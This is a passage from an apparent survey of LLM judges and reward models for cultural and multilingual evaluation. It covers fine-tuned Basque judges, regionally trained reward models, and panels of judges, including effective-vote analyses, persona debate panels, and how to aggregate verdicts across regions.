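The small Latxa judge almost matched GPT-5.2 in English and Spanish. Its large apparent lead in Basque is less certain, because the two judges have nearly equal mean squared error (the average squared distance between a judge's score and the correct one) for Basque in the same table, at 0.888 and 0.900.

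GPT-5.2's two Basque figures also can't both be right if Recon's scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, as its designers intended. The variance of such scores is 2, and the error then has a minimum that depends on the correlation r:

mean squared error ≥ 2 × (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.700, the error would have to be at least 1.02. An error of 0.900 requires a correlation of at least 0.74, so Latxa's lead in correlation may be about 0.06 or less, instead of 0.105.

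On FLASK, fine-tuning helped the small judge and harmed the large one. These correlations come from the paper's comparison of the two sizes of Latxa:

| Judge | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, before | 0.301 | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Latxa 8B, fine-tuned | 0.393 | 0.258 | 0.308 |
| Latxa 70B, before | 0.594 | 0.476 | 0.424 |
| Latxa 70B, fine-tuned | 0.440 | 0.350 | 0.336 |

GPT-5.2 was far ahead of all of them, with correlations of 0.684, 0.577 and 0.606. Those figures come from a separate table comparing judges on FLASK, which lists the untrained Latxa 70B's Basque correlation as 0.372 instead of 0.424. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Fine-tuning lowered the Basque correlation by 0.088 from the higher figure, or by 0.036 from the lower one. However, it improved the large judge's mean squared error in Basque from 2.502 to 2.077, while doubling it in English.

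The large model gave more 5s with each pass through the training data. Its agreement with people dropped notably on logic and factual accuracy and rose slightly on conciseness and readability. The authors suggest that a small model has little grading ability to lose and benefits from the extra examples, whereas a large one already grades fairly well and becomes overconfident.

Starting from a model that already knew Basque worked better than training on Basque examples. In the paper's comparison on Basque Recon, Latxa 8B trained on the English examples had a correlation of 0.760, while Llama 8B trained on the Basque ones had 0.717. This is probably because grading in Basque requires both reading Basque and applying a rubric. Latxa could already read Basque and could learn to apply a rubric from the original English examples, which had no translation errors, whereas Llama had to improve its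 Basque from machine-translated grading examples.

It is unclear how well Latxa 8B graded before fine-tuning, because its Basque correlation is given as 0.745 in the comparison with other judges but 0.460 in the comparison of model sizes. If the first figure is right, fine-tuning on English examples barely raised the correlation.

Keeping the rubrics in English helped as well. When the test instructions were in English, judges trained on English rubrics had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.56 for judges trained on translated rubrics. The study doesn't isolate the cause. Llama-based models probably follow English instructions best, and machine translation can make the difference between a score of 3 and a score of 4 less clear. Using one English rubric also keeps the scale identical in every language.

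This advantage didn't carry over to FLASK, where correlations were similar for most combinations of rubric language. Judges trained on English rubrics also gave more extreme scores there, with a mean squared error of 4.42, compared with 2.96 for judges trained on translated rubrics. Fine-tuning a judge therefore requires examples that resemble the answers it will grade, and a sample of human scores to check that the training helped.

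### Whose verdicts the judge learns

A judge can get better at grading in Basque or Telugu without getting better at cultural judgement. Suppose GPT-4 writes an English email in which a student asks a professor for a favour, then scores the email 5 and praises its relaxed, direct tone. GPT-4o translates the email faithfully into Hindi, and the example keeps the score and the praise. A judge trained on it learns that this tone is good in a Hindi email, even if many Indian professors would find it too familiar. Checking the translation for accuracy wouldn't reveal this problem.

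Examples that an LLM writes directly in the target language avoid translation errors, but they still reflect the LLM's own norms. Claude wrote M-Prometheus's Greek and Hindi examples from the 1,000 rubrics of the original English dataset. English reference answers, which improved Hercule's scores, pose a similar risk on questions of etiquette, where the ideal answer may differ between countries.

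mR3's first filter could make this worse. For a mathematics problem, discarding the examples that gpt-oss-120b got wrong removes bad reasoning. For a human preference, "wrong" means that the person and the model disagreed, so the filter also discards the cases that could have taught the new judge something its teacher had missed.

Fine-tuning also added little regional knowledge. On INCLUDE, an exam with regional questions in 44 languages, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 70.6% in the 14-billion-parameter version of mR3 and from 61.5% to 63.0% in the smallest version. None of the studies of Hercule, M-Prometheus, mR3 or the Basque judges tested for thick errors, which readers notice only by interpreting a text. They also didn't compare a judge's cultural mistakes with those of the model that supplied its training data, so they leave the plausible risk of inherited bias untested.

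Even a judge designed for culture can depend on another model's judgments. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for social situations in 19 cultures. They had LLMs turn 1,636 written norms from existing datasets into scenarios that hint at a norm without stating it. Other LLMs proposed what to do in each scenario, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the norm, scored the proposals. The reward models learned to prefer the higher-scoring proposals.

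On the researchers' own test, the larger reward model chose answers that averaged 3.92 out of 5, against 3.60 for random choice and 3.83 for the best general reward model. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored this test too, so the result partly shows that the reward model had learned to agree with that model's scores. On CultureForest, a benchmark from other researchers, the larger reward model beat random choice by 3.3 points out of 100, while every general reward model did slightly worse than random.

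The choice of reward model mattered even more in training. Qwen3-4B scored 56.2 on CultureForest before training, 24.0 after Yuan and colleagues trained it with a general reward model, and 57.6 after they trained it with their own. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores agreed with human annotators' scores about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, which supports its use as a grader. Still, a written norm only summarizes a culture, and people who live in that culture may react to an answer in ways the norm doesn't cover.

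*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* trained a reward model to write down cultural criteria before choosing an answer, and rewarded it for suitable criteria as well as for the right choice. Using several sets of preference data, this training improved on the starting model by more than 10% on average.

### Judges trained on regional raters' own judgements

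A few researchers have trained judges on the opinions of people from the regions concerned. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers to controversial questions, and trained separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

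Their method starts from a general reward model and concentrates on the pairs where local raters disagreed with it. It then gives each pair a weight:

weight = min(e^((general score of preferred answer − general score of rejected answer)/β), 1)

The constant β controls how quickly the weight falls. Suppose β = 1 and the general model scores the answer that local people preferred at 1. If it scores the rejected answer at 1.5, the pair has a weight of 0.61. If it scores the rejected answer at 4, the weight is only 0.05. Oh and colleagues reason that a huge disagreement is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view, while a small one may reflect a real difference in taste.

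Ordinary fine-tuning on local ratings raised a small starting model's average accuracy in predicting local people's choices from 58.6% to 62.1%, and the best version of the method raised it to 63.4%. The larger Tülu 3 started at 62.6% and reached 62.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0% with the best version, so local ratings made almost no difference.

On the pairs where local raters had disagreed with the general model, the small model matched the local raters only 27% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 29% with the best version of the new method. In most of these pairs, it still made the same choice as before retraining. Training only on the disagreements, without weighting them, raised agreement with the local raters on these pairs to 63%, but overall accuracy fell to 47%, worse than guessing.

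Some of these disagreements are surely noise, and the researchers don't claim to capture a country's values. Even so, the weights make local opinion count for less the further it departs from the general model. The data is also entirely in English, so it doesn't include Chilean and Mexican raters' views of Spanish answers.

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of 47 language varieties score pairs of answers on fluency, tone, local tone (such as how to ask politely for a second helping at a family dinner) and local facts. The raters came from the region of each variety, so Spanish, for example, had separate raters for Spain and Mexico. The raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84.

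Whitehouse and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two judges on about 4,400 of these pairs. For each answer, the judge received 1 point for matching the raters' score or half a point for a score one step away. It received another point if it ranked the two answers correctly. For example, if the raters gave the answers 4 and 2 and the judge gave them 5 and 2, it received 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 points.

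The table shows how often each judge correctly identified the better answer or a tie:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | |

Both trained judges overtook GPT-4.1, but the gains varied by criterion. Qwen3-4B's F1 for predicting exact scores started at about 32 out of 100 for both fluency and local tone, and rose by up to 5.7 points. For local facts, it started at 22.5 and rose by at most 0.6. Training on ratings can apparently teach a judge what sounds right in a place, but not thousands of facts about it. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest letting the judge search for those facts. Training on the English ratings alone made results worse across the 47 varieties, so the regional ratings contributed to the gains.

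They then used the trained Qwen3-4B judge to train a chatbot, leaving out local facts. People in ten languages preferred the new chatbot's answers 56% of the time and the old one's 35%. The trained Llama 4 Scout judge preferred the new answers 70% of the time and the old ones 10%. The average improvement on a five-point scale was 0.86 points by the judge's ratings and 0.36 by people's. The researchers suspect that judges reward a caricature of local style, which is a risk whenever a chatbot learns from such a judge.

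*CULTURE-CMT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines human ratings with the kind of search that *MENLO* recommends. Its judge grades English translations of Chinese social media comments. In one comment about a tennis tournament, "Ziwei" is a fan nickname for the player Alexander Zverev, but a reader without that context would think of a character in a television drama. The judge is based on Qwen3.5-27B and was trained first on 160,000 labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, then on 40,000 from people. Before each verdict, a search step looks up unfamiliar slang and names and gives the judge short hints.

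On 432 translations that people had scored, the judge was right 77.3% of the time about whether the cultural meaning came across (kappa 0.55), compared with about 73.1% without search. Wu and colleagues didn't test a version trained without the human labels, so their results can't show whether the 40,000 human judgements corrected any errors the judge had learned from Gemini's 160,000.

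## Panels of several judges

A panel combines verdicts from several judges, usually by majority vote or by averaging their scores. This can reduce the effect of random mistakes that the other judges don't repeat, but it doesn't remove a cultural bias that most of the judges share.

### Why voting can help

Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. All three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time. The majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

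The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. Under his jury theorem, if voters choose independently between two options and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

Shared errors reduce or remove the gain. In this invented example, every judge is still right 70% of the time. In the middle column, some misleading feature fools all the judges on 20% of the answers, and they err independently on the rest:

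| Number of judges | Independent errors | All wrong together on 20% of answers | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% | 70.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% | 70.0% |

In the middle case, no number of judges can bring the majority above 80%.

A majority vote does worse than a single judge when each judge is usually wrong. In *JuICE*, the six best judges each found only 19% to 31% of the errors of missing cultural context. If three independent judges each find 30% of such errors, a majority vote would catch only 21.6% of them. Accepting a flag from any one judge would catch 65.7%, but it would also include the false alarms of all three.

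### Three small judges against GPT-4

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed panels at a time when many developers used GPT-4 as their only judge. They worked at the AI company Cohere, and their panel combined three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Its main task was to decide whether a model's answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa with human verdicts on three sets of English questions:

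| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.873 (Haiku) |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel's chatbot rankings also correlated more closely with those of human voters on Chatbot Arena (0.917) than GPT-4's did (0.817). The panel cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4. Using judges from different companies reduced the effect of self-preference, since on one set of questions each model's score was most inflated when it judged itself.

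Part of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from the prompt GPT-4 was given. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's kappa was at most 0.014 higher than its best member's, and it was slightly lower on HotpotQA. Fu and Liu's multilingual panel, designed for consistency across languages, also had trouble beating its best member.

### How many independent votes nine judges provide

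Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a panel of nine judges falls short of independence. The judges were models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. People can reasonably disagree about whether, for example, "The man is a musician" follows from "A man is tuning a guitar on a stage." The dataset has labels from 100 people for each item, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

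Kohli marked each judge as right (0) or wrong (1) on 1,000 items, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' marks. A correlation of 1 would mean that two judges were wrong on exactly the same items. The average over the 36 pairs was 0.391.

The number of effective votes follows from how much an average varies. If one vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Correlated votes cancel each other's errors less well, so the average of k votes with correlation r varies more:

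variance of the average = (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Setting this equal to v/n and solving for n gives the number of independent votes that would be equally steady:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This panel of nine judges provides 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges with the same average correlation would provide 1.95, so the last four add little. Even an unlimited number of judges would provide no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

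All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Some of these errors may be minority readings. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of the dataset that people disagreed on most, and on average 35% of the human raters had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because the panel still provided only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

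Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between two models from the same company and 0.39 on average between models from different ones. The three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

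### Better ways to combine the votes

On the main task, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. Kohli repeated the test on two other inference datasets and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers. Kohli also used a simulation to estimate how accurate the majority would be if the judges' errors were independent, given each judge's accuracy and how much people disagreed about the items.

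Three other methods replaced the simple majority vote. The first, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone. The second gives more weight to accurate judges, and the third gives less weight to judges that err together. The second and third methods learned their weights from correct answers, which users often don't have.

| Method | Main task (MNLI) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
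|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by error correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The first two alternatives closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges. Weighting by error correlation closed 21% of that gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. If every judge misreads an item in the same way, no formula can detect the mistake from their votes.

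Comparing the panel with the best single judge favours the single judge, because a user needs correct answers to find out which judge is best. Qwen3-32B was best on the main task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench, so a user who picked one judge without testing might have done worse than the panel.

These English tasks covered inference and preference, not cultural knowledge. Kohli also didn't use persona prompts, which might change how the judges' errors correlate. The figure of 2.18 effective votes therefore applies to this panel on this task, and a panel that grades Nigerian etiquette could have more or fewer.

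### Larger panels and different members

Expanding the panel to 32 judges made little difference. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three inference datasets and found that the 32 judges provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

They also argue that marking each verdict right or wrong discards information. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. A judge that picks the second label agrees with many more people than one that picks the third, but both count as wrong. Li and colleagues therefore compared the panel's whole split of votes with the people's. For a single item, the comparison works like this:

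people's worth = (1 − sum of squared human shares) / squared error of the panel's shares

The numerator is the expected squared error of one randomly chosen person's label. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% among three labels, it is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. If every judge picks the first label, the panel's error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, so the panel is worth 0.54/0.26, or about two people, however many judges it has. If the judges instead split 80% to 20% between the first two labels, the error falls to 0.06 and the panel is worth nine people.

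By this measure, applied to all the items together, the 32 judges were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three datasets. Adding any number of similar judges could not raise these figures above 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A different panel of 32 was worth only 1.5 people at judging whether English internet comments were toxic, a task that depends more on social norms. Another measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from human opinion are, gave 4.2 to 6.5 on the inference tasks, so a panel's effective size depends on how it is defined.

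Choosing panel members carefully may help more than adding more. Li and colleagues began with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more varied by the last measure. These replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy but made different mistakes from the most accurate judges. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

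### When every judge makes the same cultural error

A panel can fail on a cultural task when all its judges err in the same direction. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, all five judges typically scored stories about the Xichangana community far higher than community members did, so no average of the five scores could have come close to the members' view. Ratings from a few community members could have corrected the error, because a shift that large and consistent is easy to estimate.

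Panels are more likely to reduce bias when their judges err in different directions, but mixing models from different countries doesn't guarantee that they will. The American and Chinese judges in *Jury Duty* leaned the same way on images of Chinese subjects, so a majority vote among them would have leaned that way too.

### Cultural personas that vote and debate

A panel can also consist of copies of one model, each given a different cultural persona. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, using 100 English and 100 Chinese questions about food, festivals, etiquette, daily habits and customs. A judge could label an answer as Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern, biased towards some other region, or free of bias. When asked what people usually eat for breakfast, GPT-4o answered with eggs, toast or cereal,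 which the judge labelled Western.

In the panel, copies of GPT-4o with different personas voted on the label. Tan and colleagues report that GPT-4o's English answers were free of bias 47.6% of the time according to LLM judges and 69.0% according to the panel. The lower figure is the average of eight judges working separately, and they disagreed enormously. The table gives the share of answers that each judge considered free of bias. The last column is for answers that GPT-4o produced through a debate between personas:

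| Judge | Direct answers | Answers after a cultural debate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Mistral Large | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5 | 73.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM4 9B | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average of the eight | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o persona panel | 69.0% | 86.0% |

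The fairest comparison for the panel is GPT-4o judging alone, at 60.0%. Personas and voting therefore raised the rate by 9 percentage points. The rest of the apparent 21-point gap arises because the baseline averages GPT-4o with other models.

Three of the researchers checked that the questions allowed answers from several cultures, but the paper reports no human ratings of the answers or the verdicts. The panel's higher rate could therefore mean that it cleared answers GPT-4o had wrongly called Western, or that it missed real bias. The panel also breaks ties in favour of "free of bias", so an answer would count as unbiased if two personas chose that label, two chose "Western" and one chose "East Asian". GPT-4o was judging its own answers, and Tan and colleagues ran the test only once.

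The panel was sometimes stricter than GPT-4o alone. When Mistral Large wrote answers through an ordinary debate without cultural roles, GPT-4o rated 58% of them free of bias and the panel only 40%. Voting changed the verdicts, but only comparing them with human judgments could show whether it improved them.

In the cultural debate, five personas (Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian) each answered the question. They then read each other's answers and revised their own to find common ground, and a final step merged the results. When the question was about breakfast, GPT-4o's new answer was "a staple carbohydrate with a flavorful side" and a warm drink. This is less tied to one region but less useful to someone who wants to know what to serve. An answer can avoid the bias labels by being vague, and the labels don't measure usefulness.

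The gain from the debate also depended on the judge. It was largest with GPT-4o and zero or close to zero with four of the eight judges. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B as the judge, removing the personas lowered the share of unbiased answers from 80% to 59%, so the personas did affect the wording.

The language of the question changed the kind of bias that judges found. GPT-4o labelled 40% of its own English answers Western and none East Asian, while it labelled 8% of its Chinese answers Western and 38% East Asian. By these labels, asking in Chinese seemed to replace a Western default with an East Asian one.

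### One judge voting in several languages

A panel can also consist of one judge that reads the same answer in several languages. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, had Qwen2.5-7B translate each item, judge every version separately and take the majority verdict. They also tried showing the model its conflicting verdicts and reasons and asking it to judge again. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would give 50%. These are accuracies on five of their six test sets:

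| Test | One verdict | Vote across languages | Judging again after conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 63.4% |
| Pronouns (Wino-X) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 72.9% |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| Reading (Belebele) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-ProX) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 60.3% |

Voting lowered the judge's performance to chance level on two tests and improved it slightly on the others. A probable reason is that worse verdicts in some languages outvoted better ones. Mistakes in the model's own translations may also have contributed.

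Judging again worked better and also improved GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the two tests Fu and Lu report for them. Some of the gain came from reconsidering alone, since Qwen also improved when it reviewed its verdict in one language, but seeing the conflicts between languages added more.

Fu and Lu argue that a judge gets different cases right in different languages. As evidence, they show that the share of cases that at least one language version gets right rises as they add languages. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with only two possible verdicts, one version must be right whenever versions disagree. Even a judge that flipped coins would do well on this measure. The improvement after judging again is better evidence that the disagreements are useful.

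### Which kinds of panel have evidence behind them

These kinds of panel differ in where their variety comes from:

| Kind of panel | Existing tests | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Different general models | Accuracy in English (Verga and colleagues, Kohli, Li and colleagues) and consistency across languages (Fu and Liu) | Whether voting helps to catch cultural errors |
| One model with several personas | Labels for cultural bias in English and Chinese (Tan and colleagues) | Whether people would agree with the verdicts |
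| One model in several languages | Reasoning, reading and exam questions (Fu and Lu) | Whether it works for cultural norms |
| Judges fine-tuned for different regions | None | Whether their errors differ, and whether voting helps |

A persona panel is the easiest kind to set up because it needs only one model. But its members all share that model's gaps in knowledge, and personas often don't match the people they describe.

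Judges fine-tuned for different regions could give a panel more real variety, especially if they learned from local people's ratings. Such a panel could include the reward models that Oh and colleagues trained for seven countries. But if GPT-4 or Claude supplied the training examples for every judge, the judges might inherit the same mistakes. Kohli leaves open whether specialist fine-tuning would make judges' errors more independent. Measuring how strongly those errors correlate on answers that local people had rated would test this directly.

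### Majority votes and separate verdicts

Even a panel that represented several cultures perfectly would need a way to handle disagreement among its members. A majority vote treats disagreement as error about a single right answer, which suits a factual question such as whether a university offers a certain degree. But if the question is whether a remark is rude, the members may disagree because the communities they represent do.

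Ayad and colleagues collected human ratings in twelve countries. In scenarios that invoked a stereotype, most raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria decided that the AI was stereotyping people. In the other nine countries, the majority answered "partially" or "no". If each country had one vote, "yes" would get three votes, and either "partially" or "no" would get at least five. Publishing only the winning answer would hide that most raters in three countries saw a clear problem.

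Only one of the study's 11 questions got the same majority answer in all 12 countries, and four drew opposite answers. Some of the disagreement may come from the scenarios, which differed from country to country, but a combined vote would hide the disagreement whatever its cause.

The loss grows when the same group is repeatedly outvoted. Suppose five judges represent five regions, and each decides whether 100 chatbot replies are polite:

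| Viewpoint | Replies judged polite |
|---|---|
| Region A | 98 |
| Region B | 97 |
| Region C | 99 |
| Region D | 96 |
| Region E | 70 |
| Majority of the five | 100 |

In this invented case, no reply offends three regions at once, so the majority approves all 100. Users in Region E would still find 30 of them rude. A chatbot trained on the majority verdicts would not learn to avoid those replies, because they earn the same reward as the polite ones.

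Averaging scores can hide a disagreement too. If American raters give a convenience-store meal a 2 and Chinese raters give it a 5, the average of 3.5 describes neither group's opinion.

*Jury Duty* recommends reporting a judge's agreement with each group of raters separately. A judge whose scores correlate at 0.50 with American raters and 0.10 with Chinese ones has a cultural lean that one combined figure would hide. On the study's images, the best judge agreed more with the group it matched better (weighted kappa 0.27) than the two groups of people agreed with each other (below zero), but this was because its scores leaned toward that group's.

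A filter that must accept or block an answer needs a rule for turning the judges' separate verdicts into one decision. It could apply the verdict for the user's own region, if the region is known and the user shares its norms. It could also block any answer that at least one judge rejects, but it would then block more good answers. If five judges each wrongly reject 10% of good answers and their errors are independent, the filter will block 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of good answers. Sending disputed answers to a person avoids some of these errors but costs more.

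A panel's vote split preserves more information than the winning label alone, but it is a poor estimate of how people divide. In Kohli's main test, about 27% of the panel's votes would have to change label to match the human split. The figure was 19% for the items people agreed on most and 35% for the items they disagreed on most.

A verdict labelled "Region E" can also mislead if the judge only imitates a stereotype of that region, so each viewpoint needs to be checked separately against ratings from local people. At the roughly $1.60 per rating that Ayad and colleagues paid, three local raters for each of 100 answers would cost about $480 per region, or $2,400 for all five.
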